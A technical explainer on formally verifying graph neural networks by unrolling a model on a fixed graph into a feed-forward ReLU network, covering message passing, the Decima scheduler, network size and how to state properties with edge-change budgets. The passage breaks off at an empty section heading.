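# Verifying graph neural networks by unrolling them into feed-forward networks

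## Graph neural networks and what a verifier proves about them

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers attached to each node. Engineers have applied these networks to fraud detection, molecules, power grids and scheduling work on computer clusters. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers, and a verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. A yearly competition for verifiers of ordinary neural networks has run since 2020. Far fewer tools accept graph neural networks because of how these networks compute.

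### Graphs, feed-forward networks and ReLU

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) represents a graph with N nodes as a pair (A, X). The adjacency matrix A is an N-by-N table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j when an edge runs from node i to node j. The matrix X has one row per node, containing that node's feature vector. If the nodes are accounts in a payment network, the features might include an account's age and its number of transactions. The features are real numbers that can change by any small amount, whereas an edge can only be present or absent.

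A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a vector of fixed length and returns another. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) allow three kinds of layer in *Inferring Properties of Graph Neural Network*. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned vector. A ReLU layer replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A max-pooling layer takes the largest value in each of several predetermined groups of entries. Some networks instead use Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant.

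A network with two inputs is enough to show what a verifier has to deal with:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂

On the inputs 3 and 1, the network computes h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 2. In general, y is the distance between the two inputs. When the inputs differ, one ReLU passes its value through and the other outputs zero, so the network is affine on each side of the line x₁ = x₂ and has a kink along it. A realistic network has thousands of ReLUs, whose kinks divide the input space into a very large number of pieces on which the network is affine.

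### Message passing

A graph neural network applies small feed-forward networks to the nodes of a graph and lets the edges determine which results to combine. Nguyen and colleagues write one layer as

xᵢ′ = update( xᵢ , aggregate{ message(xᵢ, xⱼ, rⱼᵢ) : there is an edge from j to i } )

where xᵢ is the current vector of node i and rⱼᵢ holds any features of the edge from j to i. The message function runs once per edge. Aggregation, usually a sum, a mean or a maximum, condenses all the messages arriving at a node into one vector, however many there are and in whatever order they come. The update function combines that vector with the node's own. The vector a node holds after some message passing is its embedding.

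Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with breadth-first search, a procedure that explores a graph outward from a starting point. Each node carries a 1 if the search has visited it and a 0 if not. The message is the sender's number, aggregation is the maximum, and the update keeps the result unchanged. In their seven-node graph an edge runs from node 1 to node 3, and node 0 receives edges from nodes 1, 2 and 4. Node 1 carries a 1, so after one layer nodes 0 and 3 carry a 1 as well. (Under this rule a node keeps its own 1 only if it has an edge to itself or from another visited node.)

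None of the three functions depends on the size of the graph. Every node uses the same message and update functions, with the same weights, so a model trained on graphs of twenty nodes will run on a graph of two thousand.

### Two schedules for the same idea

The order in which nodes update differs between models, and it matters a good deal for verification. Most models use fixed-round message passing: all nodes update together, a set number of times. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, work with a model of this kind, in which layer k computes

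hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU( W₁⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + W₂⁽ᵏ⁾ aggr{ hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : there is an edge from u to v } + b⁽ᵏ⁾ )

Here hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the embedding of node v after k rounds, hᵥ⁽⁰⁾ is its feature vector, and the matrices W₁⁽ᵏ⁾ and W₂⁽ᵏ⁾ and the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ hold the learned weights of layer k. The last layer omits the ReLU. The number of layers determines the depth of the computation, so a three-layer model performs three rounds whether the graph has ten nodes or ten million. The graph determines the width, since each round produces one vector per node, and the wiring, since the edges determine which vectors enter which sum. After K rounds, therefore, only nodes within K steps of a target node can have affected it, so a proof about that node can ignore the rest of the graph.

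In dependency-order message passing, a node updates only after the nodes it depends on, so the graph also determines the depth of the unrolled network. The best-studied case for verification is Decima, a scheduler for clusters running the data-processing system Spark, which Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*. A Spark job is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its edges have a direction and never form a loop. Each node is a stage of the job, a set of tasks that run the same code on different pieces of data. An edge from one stage to another means that the second stage needs the first one's output and cannot start until the first finishes. The scheduler repeatedly chooses which stage gets the next free executors, the processes that carry out tasks.

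Mao and colleagues considered putting the whole state of the cluster into one long vector and rejected the idea. A vector of fixed length cannot hold an arbitrary number of jobs of arbitrary shape, and even with a cap on jobs and stages it would need a large network that is hard to train. Decima instead gives each stage five features: the number of tasks left, their average duration, the number of executors now working on the stage, the number of executors available, and whether those are local to the job. It then computes an embedding for each stage i from the embeddings of its children, the stages that use its output:

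eᵢ = g( Σⱼ f(eⱼ) ) + xᵢ,  where j runs over the children of i

The functions f and g are small feed-forward networks, each with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Decima uses the same pair at every stage and every step. It computes embeddings backwards through the job, starting at the leaves, which are the stages with no children. When it reaches a stage that is ready to run, that stage's embedding can reflect all the work that depends on it.

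The outer function g lets the network approximate a maximum, which a good scheduler needs to find a job's critical path, the most time-consuming chain of dependent work. To compute the critical path, each stage must take the maximum over its children and add its own work. A plain sum of transformed embeddings cannot produce this maximum, but a sum with a function applied before and after it can approximate it arbitrarily closely, because (1/n) log Σⱼ exp(n aⱼ) approaches the largest aⱼ as n grows.

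From the stage embeddings Decima computes a summary vector for each job and another for the whole cluster, again by message passing but with separate versions of f and g. A further network turns a stage's embedding and the two summaries into a score. Only stages whose parents have finished and which still have waiting tasks are eligible. In Mao and colleagues' design the scheduler converts the scores into probabilities and draws a stage at random, with higher scores more likely. Wu and colleagues, who built the verifier vegas to check Decima, model it as always running the highest-scoring eligible stage, and their proofs are about that version. (Another small network, which caps the number of executors per job, plays no part in the choice of stage.)

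The whole model has 12,736 parameters, regardless of the number of jobs. On a 25-node Spark cluster, it cut average job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned scheduling rules, and by up to half under heavy load.

The depth of the computation depends on the job's shape. Consider two jobs of five stages each, processed with the same weights. In the first, the stages form a chain. The leaf's embedding is available at once, but the other four must follow one after another, so the computation applies f and g four times in succession. In the second, one stage has four children, all leaves, so one application is enough. The first computation is therefore about four times as deep. A chain of fifty stages would need forty-nine successive applications.

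Wu and colleagues note that implementations run message passing for a fixed number of rounds, starting from a chosen set of nodes and moving to their neighbours in each round. The longest path then sets the depth only up to that limit. They report a single depth for the Decima networks in their single-step tests, 140 layers with affine and activation layers counted separately, which would fit such a limit. The graph still determines which nodes update in each round.

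### What a verifier answers

A verifier takes a network and a property, which is a claim that every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. For example, the property might be that y is at most 1.5 whenever both inputs to the small network above lie between 0 and 1. The verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the set breaks the property. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input that breaks it. "Unknown" means that the method was too coarse to settle the question or ran out of time.

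All three can occur on the small network. Suppose a verifier tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can take, a simple form of bound propagation. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2.5. For the claim that y never exceeds 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the claim is true, because the bounds don't capture that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1, and the other case is symmetric. For the stricter claim that y never exceeds 0.5, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample.

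A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Liu and colleagues call a method "exact" if it is both. The method that only tracks bounds is sound but incomplete. Adding the case split makes it complete on this network, but each ReLU whose input can have either sign doubles the number of possible cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Liu and colleagues argue that exact methods justify the extra computation when the stakes are high, because an inconclusive answer then offers little assurance.

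Fast checks can be useful even when they are incomplete, meaning they may return "unknown". *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) replaces a general-purpose optimisation solver with such checks and reports much better performance than earlier methods. It addresses robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the classification unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting tool as a branch-and-bound method, which splits a problem it cannot settle into smaller ones and tries to settle those.

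A refutation is much easier to check than a proof, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample. The yearly competition relies on this when two tools disagree. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the burden of proof falls on the tool reporting a violation, and the organisers run its counterexample themselves. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. Not every entrant is sound, however. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs it finds, and may report a property as proved if no input it tries violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

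That is testing, and it can miss violations even on the small network. The claim that y never exceeds 0.999 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1 is false, but only about one random input in a million shows it, so a thousand random tests would miss the violation 99.9% of the time. An attack, which searches for a violation instead of sampling at random, would find this one quickly. On a large network, an attack can fail because no violation exists or because the search got stuck, and the failure doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues likewise say that failing to find an attack on a graph neural network does not imply that the network is robust.

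Sampling can support a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of its verification tool that draws 9,230 sample inputs per property for an object-detection network and computes a set of outputs. With confidence of at least 99.9%, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside that set. The set may still omit the outputs of some inputs, and the guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, because they are not drawn from that distribution.

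### Why a standard verifier cannot take a graph neural network as it stands

A standard verifier requires one fixed network with inputs of a fixed size. The competition defines a task as one network, one property and one time limit. The common language for stating properties, which Roy, Antony and colleagues set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), requires the user to declare every input's shape as a list of whole numbers, and conditions refer to individual entries by position. No single list fits a model that accepts graphs of both 40 and 41 nodes.

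Padding every graph to some maximum size would fix the shape, but the adjacency matrix would then become an input too, and the network would have to multiply its entries by embeddings that also depend on the input. The affine layers of a feed-forward network multiply inputs only by constants. With dependency-order message passing, the padded network would also need enough layers for the longest path any permitted graph could contain.

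The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 tasks, and Ladner and colleagues list no graph neural network among them. The benchmark called "cora" shares its name with a well-known citation graph but consists of image classifiers. One entrant, Agate, could not yet handle operations whose output size depends on the input. Tumlin and colleagues compare sixteen verification tools and mark two as supporting graph neural networks, including their own, and a third as supporting them in part. Their method takes the graph's connections as given and carries them along with the set of possible node and edge features, so only the features are uncertain. They tried it on models of a standard 24-bus power grid.

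Fixing the connections makes the problem tractable. Once A is a constant, the number of nodes, the order of updates and the terms in every sum are all known, so we can write the model's computation on that graph as one ordinary network. A different graph gives a different network, so Wu and colleagues needed a verifier that could handle varying architectures even to check several properties of the same Decima model. The two questions are therefore what a verifier can prove about a model on one graph, for every allowed setting of the node features, and what, if anything, that establishes about the same model on other graphs.

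## Turning a model and a graph into a feed-forward network

Researchers first unrolled recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. A recurrent network applies the same function at every position and passes the result on to the next, so a longer sequence takes more computation. For a sequence of exactly ten items, ten copies of that function in a row give the same answer and form an ordinary feed-forward network. In *Toward the Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2022) took this technique from a 2020 paper by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz on verifying recurrent networks and proposed it for graphs. This is a small extension because a sequence is already a graph in which each item has an edge to the next. On other graphs, the connections between copies branch and merge where the edges do.

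At that point they had worked through only a few small examples by hand. They admitted that the approach might not scale and warned that a large input graph gives a large feed-forward network. Wu and colleagues later wrote a working converter for the Decima scheduler. It takes the structure of the waiting jobs and the model's architecture, and returns a network that maps stage features to stage scores. Nguyen and colleagues built another converter into GNN-Infer, a tool that infers properties of graph neural networks, and proved the conversion correct in their 2024 paper.

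### The procedure

The conversion takes one graph, a target node whose output the property is about, and a model with a fixed number K of message-passing rounds. It has four steps.

1. Fix the edges. For each node, list the nodes that have an edge into it. These lists are constants from now on. The node features, and any edge features, stay variable and become the inputs of the new network.
2. Copy the shared functions. For every round, make one copy of the message function per edge and one copy of the update function per node. All copies of a function within a round have the same weights.
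3. Wire the copies. The message copy for the edge from u to v reads the vectors that u and v held after the previous round. Its output goes to the aggregation at v, and v's update copy reads the aggregated vector together with v's own.
4. Prune. Work backwards from the target and delete every copy whose output never reaches it.

The last step can save many node updates. In the final round, K, only the target has to update. In the round before, the nodes with an edge into the target also have to update. In general, round k involves only the nodes that can reach the target in at most K − k steps along edges. Nguyen and colleagues gave an example in 2022 with three nodes and two layers. All three nodes update in the first layer but only the target updates in the second, which makes four updates instead of six.

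Pruning saves much more on a large, sparse graph. Suppose every node has ten neighbours, edges run both ways and there are no short loops. A three-round model then needs 101 updates in the first round, 11 in the second and one in the third, and it reads the features of 911 nodes. These numbers are the same whether the graph has a thousand nodes or a million. Without pruning, the thousand-node graph would need 3,000 updates. A single neighbour with thousands of connections removes most of this saving, because the first round must then update all the nodes it connects to.

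Pruning does not change the target's output, as long as the converter counts each node's neighbours before deleting anything. Some models scale each message by the sender's number of neighbours, and pruning removes some neighbours of the nodes at the boundary of the region it keeps.

There is also a more drastic way to shrink the graph, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in the same 2022 paper. An explanation tool rates how much each edge and node contributes to the model's output, and the converter keeps only the influential part. The resulting network is small, but nodes outside the kept part can still change the target's output, so it equals the model only on a graph that consists of that part and nothing else. (Extending such results to larger graphs is a separate problem.)

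### One round as a matrix

For the fixed-round model that Liu and colleagues verify, a whole round with sum aggregation fits on one line. Stack the vectors of all N nodes into one long vector h. Then the next round's vectors are

h′ = ReLU( (I⊗W₁ + Aᵀ⊗W₂) h + 1⊗b )

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times the whole right-hand matrix. Since I is the N-by-N identity matrix, I⊗W₁ places a copy of W₁ in every diagonal block, where it multiplies a node's own vector. The term Aᵀ⊗W₂ places a copy of W₂ in block row v and block column u whenever an edge runs from u to v. A is transposed because its row i lists the edges leaving node i, but a node receives messages along the edges entering it. On an undirected graph, A equals its transpose and the bracket is I⊗W₁ + A⊗W₂. The vector 1 is a column of N ones, so 1⊗b repeats the learned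 vector b once per node.

With one number per node, W₁ and W₂ are single weights w₁ and w₂. For a chain a→b→c, the matrix has the rows (w₁, 0, 0), (w₂, w₁, 0) and (0, w₂, w₁). If a and b both point to c, the rows are (w₁, 0, 0), (0, w₁, 0) and (w₂, w₂, w₁). Both matrices contain the same two weights in different positions.

Once the graph is fixed, everything in the bracket is a constant, so a round is one affine layer followed by one ReLU layer. The affine layer's matrix is mostly zeros. On a graph of 100 nodes and 300 directed edges, with vectors of length 16, it has 2,560,000 entries, and at most 102,400 of them are nonzero. Those are all copies of the 512 learned numbers in W₁ and W₂.

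Mean aggregation uses D⁻¹Aᵀ in place of Aᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of incoming edges. A node with no incoming edges gets a row of zeros. The divisors are constants, so the operation is still affine. It would stop being affine if the property allowed edges to appear or disappear, because the divisors would then vary too.

The maximum is not affine, but a ReLU can compute it:

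max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

The maximum of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), since the ReLU adds the difference if b is larger and nothing otherwise. For k incoming messages, this takes k − 1 comparisons for each entry of the vector. Comparing the messages one after another adds k − 1 ReLU layers, whereas comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, adds only about log₂ k. A small example is the breadth-first search model on two nodes, with an edge from node 1 to node 0 and an edge from each node to itself so that visited nodes stay visited. The unrolled network maps (s₀, s₁) to (s₀ + ReLU(s₁ − s₀), s₁). Nguyen and colleagues don't rewrite the maximum this way because their definition of a feed-forward network already includes max-pooling layers, but the rewriting is necessary for a verifier that accepts only affine and ReLU layers.

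When the message function has hidden layers, a ReLU sits between the sender's vector and the sum, so one matrix can no longer represent the round. GNN-Infer handles this by numbering the edges and multiplying h by a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the sender's vector for each edge. It selects the receivers' vectors the same way. The unrolled round then runs a copy of the message function for each edge, combines the results for each receiver and runs the update copies. If the message is just W₂ times the sender's vector, the selection, message and sum steps multiply out to Aᵀ⊗W₂ again.

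### Why attention does not reduce to ReLUs

Some graph neural networks use attention: they compute from the features how much weight each incoming message gets. In a typical version node v receives

Σᵤ αᵤᵥ W hᵤ,  where αᵤᵥ = exp(sᵤᵥ) / Σ_w exp(s_wv)

and the score sᵤᵥ depends on the vectors of u and v. Fixing the edges settles which terms are in the sum, but the coefficients still vary with the input, so the layer multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another.

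A node with two neighbours illustrates the consequence. If the neighbours have the single features 0 and x, W is 1, and each neighbour's score equals its feature, the node receives x·eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This function is not affine on any interval. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces, so no ReLU network equals the function on any interval. A ReLU network can approximate it as closely as desired over a bounded range, but a proof about the approximation carries over to the model only if it leaves a margin for the approximation error. The alternative is to use a verifier that can bound products and exponentials directly.

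Attention does not complicate the unrolling in two special cases, because its coefficients are constant. When a node has a single incoming edge, that edge always has weight 1. The coefficients are also constant if the property fixes all the features that determine the attention scores.

Leaky ReLU, which Decima uses, causes no such trouble. With slope α for negative numbers, it equals αx + (1 − α)ReLU(x).

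### The proof that an equivalent network exists

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the conversion works for every graph and every model that fits their definition. The definition requires the message and update functions to be feed-forward networks and the aggregation to be a linear combination or a maximum, so it excludes attention.

By the first lemma, feed-forward networks with the same number of layers can be placed side by side to form a single feed-forward network. This covers the many copies that run at once within a round. By the second lemma, feeding the output of one feed-forward network into another also gives a feed-forward network, which covers the passage from one round to the next.

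The step specific to graphs is in the third lemma, which shows that one message-passing layer reduces to a feed-forward network when the edges are fixed. Each message is a feed-forward function of vectors that earlier feed-forward layers produced, so the second lemma applies to it. Because the edges are fixed, each node always receives the same number of messages. A sum is therefore a linear combination with every coefficient equal to 1, a mean is a linear combination with every coefficient equal to 1 divided by the number of incoming edges, and a maximum is a pooling layer over a group of fixed size. The update function is a feed-forward network by assumption.

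The theorem follows by induction on the number of layers. A model with one layer reduces to a feed-forward network by the third lemma. If the first k layers reduce to a feed-forward network, the second lemma joins that network with the one for layer k + 1.

Nguyen and colleagues call their algorithm sound because the new network computes the same function as the model on that graph, and complete because such a network exists for every pair of model and graph. Both terms describe the conversion, so a verifier run on the converted network may still be incomplete and return "unknown".

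The printed proof treats layers placed side by side as if they were all of the same kind. That is true of copies of the same function, but a node's own vector goes straight to the update function while its neighbours' vectors pass through the message layers. A converter therefore has to pass the node's own vector through those layers unchanged. An affine layer can copy a value, and a max-pooling layer can take the maximum of a group of one. A ReLU layer can preserve a value with two neurons, using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the theorem stands. The algorithm's pseudocode passes only the aggregated messages to the update function and omits the node's own vector, which the definition includes. Following the pseudocode literally would convert Decima incorrectly, since Decima adds each stage's own features at the end of every update.

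The definition also assumes that all nodes update together in every layer, but the argument extends to message passing in dependency order. If we sort the nodes so that each comes after the nodes it depends on, the induction can run over positions in that order instead of over rounds.

### Two graphs on which the same model behaves differently

The theorem gives one network per graph, and the networks for two similar graphs can have different properties. Consider a model with one feature per node, each between 0 and 1, which updates nodes in dependency order by the rule

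eᵥ = xᵥ + ReLU( Σ eᵤ − 1 ),  where u runs over the nodes with an edge into v

A node with no incoming edges has an empty sum, and ReLU(−1) is zero, so its embedding is just its feature. On the chain a→b→c the unrolled network is

e_b = x_b + ReLU(x_a − 1),  e_c = x_c + ReLU(e_b − 1)

The unrolled network applies two ReLUs in sequence. Since x_a is at most 1, the first ReLU always outputs zero, so e_b equals x_b. Since x_b is also at most 1, the second ReLU always outputs zero, so e_c equals x_c and never exceeds 1.

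Now let a and b both point to c, which makes a small star. The unrolled network has a single ReLU step:

e_c = x_c + ReLU(x_a + x_b − 1)

When all three features are 1, e_c is 2.

The property "e_c is at most 1.5" therefore holds on the chain, where simple bound propagation is enough to prove it, and fails on the star, where the input (1, 1, 1) refutes it. The two graphs have the same number of nodes and edges, and the model applies the same rule with the same weights to both. Matching in these ways is not enough to show that a proof from one graph is valid on another.

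The property fails on the star because the star adds two embeddings in one sum, not because the two networks differ in depth. If the model ran two fixed rounds on both graphs, starting from the features, both unrolled networks would have two ReLU steps. The star's second round would recompute the values from its first, and the property would still hold on the chain and fail on the star. Adding the edge a→c to the chain also makes the property fail, because e_c becomes x_c + ReLU(x_a + e_b − 1), which can reach 2.

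### Renumbering the nodes

To stack the node vectors, somebody has to number the nodes, and the numbering is arbitrary. Fortunately it makes no difference to what a verifier can prove. Let P be the matrix that puts the nodes in a new order, so that the adjacency matrix becomes PAPᵀ. Then

(P⊗I)(I⊗W₁ + Aᵀ⊗W₂) = (I⊗W₁ + (PAPᵀ)ᵀ⊗W₂)(P⊗I)

Applying the original graph's layer and then reordering its outputs gives the same numbers as reordering the inputs and then applying the renumbered graph's layer. The learned vector b and ReLU preserve this equality because b is the same for every node and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Repeating the argument for each round shows that the unrolled network for the renumbered graph is the original one with its neurons renamed.

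The names a, b and c can be placed along a three-node chain in six ways, and one proof covers all six, provided the node names in the property change to match. The properties that GNN-Infer derives from an unrolled network therefore apply to any graph isomorphic to the one it unrolled, meaning any graph that matches it exactly after its nodes are renamed. The star is not isomorphic to the chain, so renaming nodes cannot extend the proof to it.

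### Skip connections

The chain with the extra edge a→c also shows why unrolled networks are seldom simple stacks of layers. Nodes b and c both use the embedding of a, but c uses it one step later, so a skip connection has to carry it past the ReLU at b. Dependency-order message passing creates a skip connection wherever a node feeds others at different depths. The update rule adds more, because xᵥ joins the result after the ReLU. In Decima, each stage's features bypass both f and g.

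Wu and colleagues found that the unrolled Decima networks contain many such links, which they call residual connections. To their knowledge in 2022, no off-the-shelf verifier could take these networks without substantial extra work, and they wrote their own bound propagation to handle arbitrary skip connections. The links also constrain the order in which layers are processed, because a method that tightens bounds backwards from the output must handle every layer that uses a value before the layer that produced it. Wu and colleagues found a suitable order by treating the layers as nodes of a directed acyclic graph.

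A converter can remove all skip connections by carrying each value x through the intermediate layers as the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. This requires two neurons per value in each intermediate ReLU layer. It can also make proofs harder when x may have either sign, because a verifier that approximates each ReLU separately does not preserve this exact relation and loses a little precision at every layer. When x is known to be non-negative, a single neuron can carry it without any loss of precision.

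### How large the unrolled network is

Suppose f has ℓ_f ReLU layers with n_f neurons in total, and g has ℓ_g layers with n_g neurons. Assume an update rule like Decima's, eᵥ = g(Σ f(eᵤ)) + xᵥ. Each message depends only on its sender, so one copy of f per sending node is enough. Let N be the number of nodes, S the number that send messages, R the number that receive them, and H the number of edges on the longest path in the direction messages travel. Before pruning, the sizes are as follows.

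| | Fixed-round, K rounds | Dependency order |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers | K(ℓ_f + ℓ_g) | H(ℓ_f + ℓ_g) |
| ReLU neurons | K(S·n_f + N·n_g) | S·n_f + R·n_g |

Each node updates once in dependency order, so the number of neurons grows with the number of nodes. A node that receives no messages needs no copy of g, because g(0) is a constant, but it still needs a copy of f if it sends messages. If messages also depend on the receiver or on edge features, the number of edges replaces S. Maximum aggregation needs additional neurons for its comparisons.

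The two five-stage jobs from the introduction to Decima illustrate the size of the unrolled networks. With hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, each copy of f or g has 48 neurons. In dependency order, the job whose stages form a chain unrolls into 16 ReLU layers with 384 neurons, and the job in which one stage has four leaf children unrolls into 4 layers with 240 neurons. With four fixed rounds, each job would unroll into 16 layers with 1,728 neurons.

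Some models go through the graph in dependency order more than once. *A Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Online Scheduling Coflows* (2021) describes a scheduler for coflows, which are groups of related data transfers. Its network updates the nodes of a job in successive batches, each after the one before, and then repeats the pass. In the paper's example, the jobs have at most three batches and the network makes two passes. A program that finishes the first pass before starting the second performs six batch updates in a row. The unrolled network can be shallower if each update uses only the earlier batches of the same pass and the node's own vector from the previous pass, because the second pass can then update the first batch while the first pass updates the second batch. In that case, the longest chain of dependent updates through L passes and B batches is L + B − 1, which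 is four in this example.

### The unrolled Decima network

Decima's input is a set of jobs with no edges between them. The matrix A therefore has one block per job, and each job's stage embeddings unroll into a separate network. Summary nodes connect these networks. In Mao and colleagues' design, each job has a summary node whose children are all the job's stages, and a single global node has all the job summaries as children. Both kinds of summary use the ordinary update rule, so the converter treats them as two further steps of message passing. The unrolled network ends with one copy of the scoring network for each stage that is eligible to run.

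Every score depends on the global summary, which every stage of every job can affect, so pruning by distance removes no stages. The unrolled network can at least end at the scores, because Wu and colleagues verify the version of Decima that always runs the highest-scoring eligible stage.

The unrolled network has 140 layers, counting both affine and activation layers. Wu and colleagues note that verifiers of the time typically targeted networks with fewer than 20. The median number of activations, each a Leaky ReLU, is 5,845 for states with 5 jobs and 10,997 for states with 10. Jobs in their tests had 9.2 stages on average, so there are roughly 120 to 127 activations per stage. Doubling the number of jobs multiplied the median count by 1.88, close to the proportional growth that the formula for dependency order predicts.

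Neither paper states whether the depth of 140 depends on the graph or comes from padding to a fixed maximum. Mao and colleagues describe message passing without capping the number of steps. Wu and colleagues mention a fixed number of rounds, but their appendices, which list layer sizes and training settings, do not give the number.

The depth was probably padded to a fixed maximum. They report medians for the activations, which vary from one state to the next, but a single depth of 140 for all 298 test cases, with 5 jobs and with 10. The number of stages per job varied by about 4.2 either side of the average, so the longest paths almost certainly varied too, and a depth that followed the longest path would have varied with them. This evidence is indirect, since 140 could also be a typical or a largest value.

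If so, the padding affects the depth but hardly affects the width. Wu and colleagues list the layers of the embedding networks as having 16, 8, 8, 16, 8 and 8 neurons. If the list covers f followed by g, one update of one stage takes 64 activations and 12 layers. Three rounds in which every stage updated would take 192 activations per stage, well above the observed 120 or so, but 140 layers leave room for many more than three rounds. So most stages must update only once, when their turn comes, and later rounds carry their embeddings along unchanged. This makes the network long and thin. If half of the 140 layers are activation layers, each has about 84 neurons in a typical five-job state.

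Anyone unrolling such a model has to take the number of rounds from the program that actually runs. Suppose the program stops after eight rounds and a job contains a chain of twelve stages. The stage at the top of the chain then receives nothing from the far end, but a network unrolled along the full longest path would include that work in its score. A proof about that network would therefore concern a different function from the one the program computes. Layer sizes should also come from the program. Wu and colleagues trained their model with Decima's published code and default settings, and the layers they list are smaller than those Mao and colleagues describe.

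## Stating the property to be proved

A verifier analyses the function that unrolling produces, and the property determines what a proof about that function means. Wu and colleagues write a property as φ_in → φ_out, where φ_in describes the input set and φ_out is the condition on the output.

A verifier cannot check whether the property expresses what its author intended. If the input set is too small, it leaves out cases the model will be given. If the set is too large, the verifier may refute the property with an input that could never occur.

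### Features that vary on a fixed graph

The simplest input set keeps every edge and lets each feature vary within a range. A verifier for feed-forward networks is then enough, as Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*.

Liu and colleagues used such a set on a model that detects fraudulent Amazon users. One feature is username length, which a fraudster can easily choose. They let that feature vary between 1 and 10 and held everything else fixed. With mean aggregation, 29.1% of the nodes they tested changed class for some value in the range.

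The encoding treats every feature as a real number, so the range can include a username of 3.7 characters. A proof over this range remains valid for real usernames because it covers every whole number in the range. However, a user couldn't exploit a counterexample at 3.7 characters unless a nearby whole number also worked. A mixed-integer program can rule out such counterexamples by requiring the feature to be a whole number.

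### Edges that vary within a budget

When edges can change too, the property must specify which edges and how many. Liu and colleagues start from a graph with nodes V, edges E and features X. They add a set F of candidate edges, a global budget Δ, a local budget δᵥ for each node v, and a range from l to u for each feature of each node. The input set contains every graph with the same nodes, edges E′ and features X′ that meets four conditions:

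1. E \ F ⊆ E′ ⊆ E ∪ F. Only candidate edges may change: those present may disappear and those absent may appear.
2. |E \ E′| + |E′ \ E| ≤ Δ. Deletions and additions together stay within the global budget.
3. |N(v) \ N′(v)| + |N′(v) \ N(v)| ≤ δᵥ for every node v, where N(v) and N′(v) are the nodes with an edge into v before and after the change.
4. l ≤ x′ ≤ u for every feature of every node.

Setting Δ to zero gives back the fixed graph with varying features. Setting F equal to E allows deletions only.

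The chain a→b→c from the previous section shows that the choice of F can determine whether a property holds. The property there was that e_c is at most 1.5 when all features lie between 0 and 1. If F contains only the chain's own two edges, the property holds under any budget, because no deletion can raise e_c above 1. If F also contains a→c, a global budget of 1 is enough to violate the property. With a global budget of 2, the input set also includes the star, which is formed by deleting a→b and adding a→c. These changes affect different receiving nodes, so local budgets of 1 still allow the star.

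Additions also make the input set far larger. On a directed graph with 20 nodes and 40 edges, deleting at most five edges gives 760,099 possible graphs. Changing any five or fewer of the 380 possible edges gives about 65 billion. Hojny and colleagues therefore allow only deletions on large citation graphs. Deletions also never bring a new node within reach of the target, whereas one added edge could connect the target to any of thousands of nodes. Hojny and colleagues also warn that a large enough budget makes the problem meaningless, since the changed graph could be any graph.

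Budgets can also be much tighter than they look. For whole-graph classification, Hojny and colleagues set a global budget of 1% to 10% of the number of edges, but they also give each node the local budget

δᵥ = max(0, dᵥ − d_max + s)

where dᵥ is the number of edges at v, d_max is the largest such number in the graph, and s is 2, 3 or 4. With s = 2, the best-connected nodes may each have two edges changed, nodes with one edge fewer may have one changed, and all other nodes have a budget of zero. Their graphs are undirected, so a change counts against both ends of the edge. Only edges between the best-connected nodes can therefore change, however generous the global budget.

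In their experiments with added edges, Liu and colleagues sampled a few absent edges per node and put only those in F. Their verifier is exact with respect to F, but adding an edge outside the sample could still change the prediction of a node proved robust. The definition also keeps V fixed, so no choice of F covers new nodes. For example, a proof about a payment network under this definition does not cover an attacker who opens new accounts.

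The four conditions count edges regardless of what they represent. The graphs in the MUTAG dataset are molecules, and adding or deleting a bond easily produces a structure that cannot exist. Liu and colleagues found that a single edge change led their mean-aggregation model to false positives in 12.7% of cases. Whether that matters depends on whether an earlier step rejects invalid molecules before they reach the model.

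### Any graph in a class

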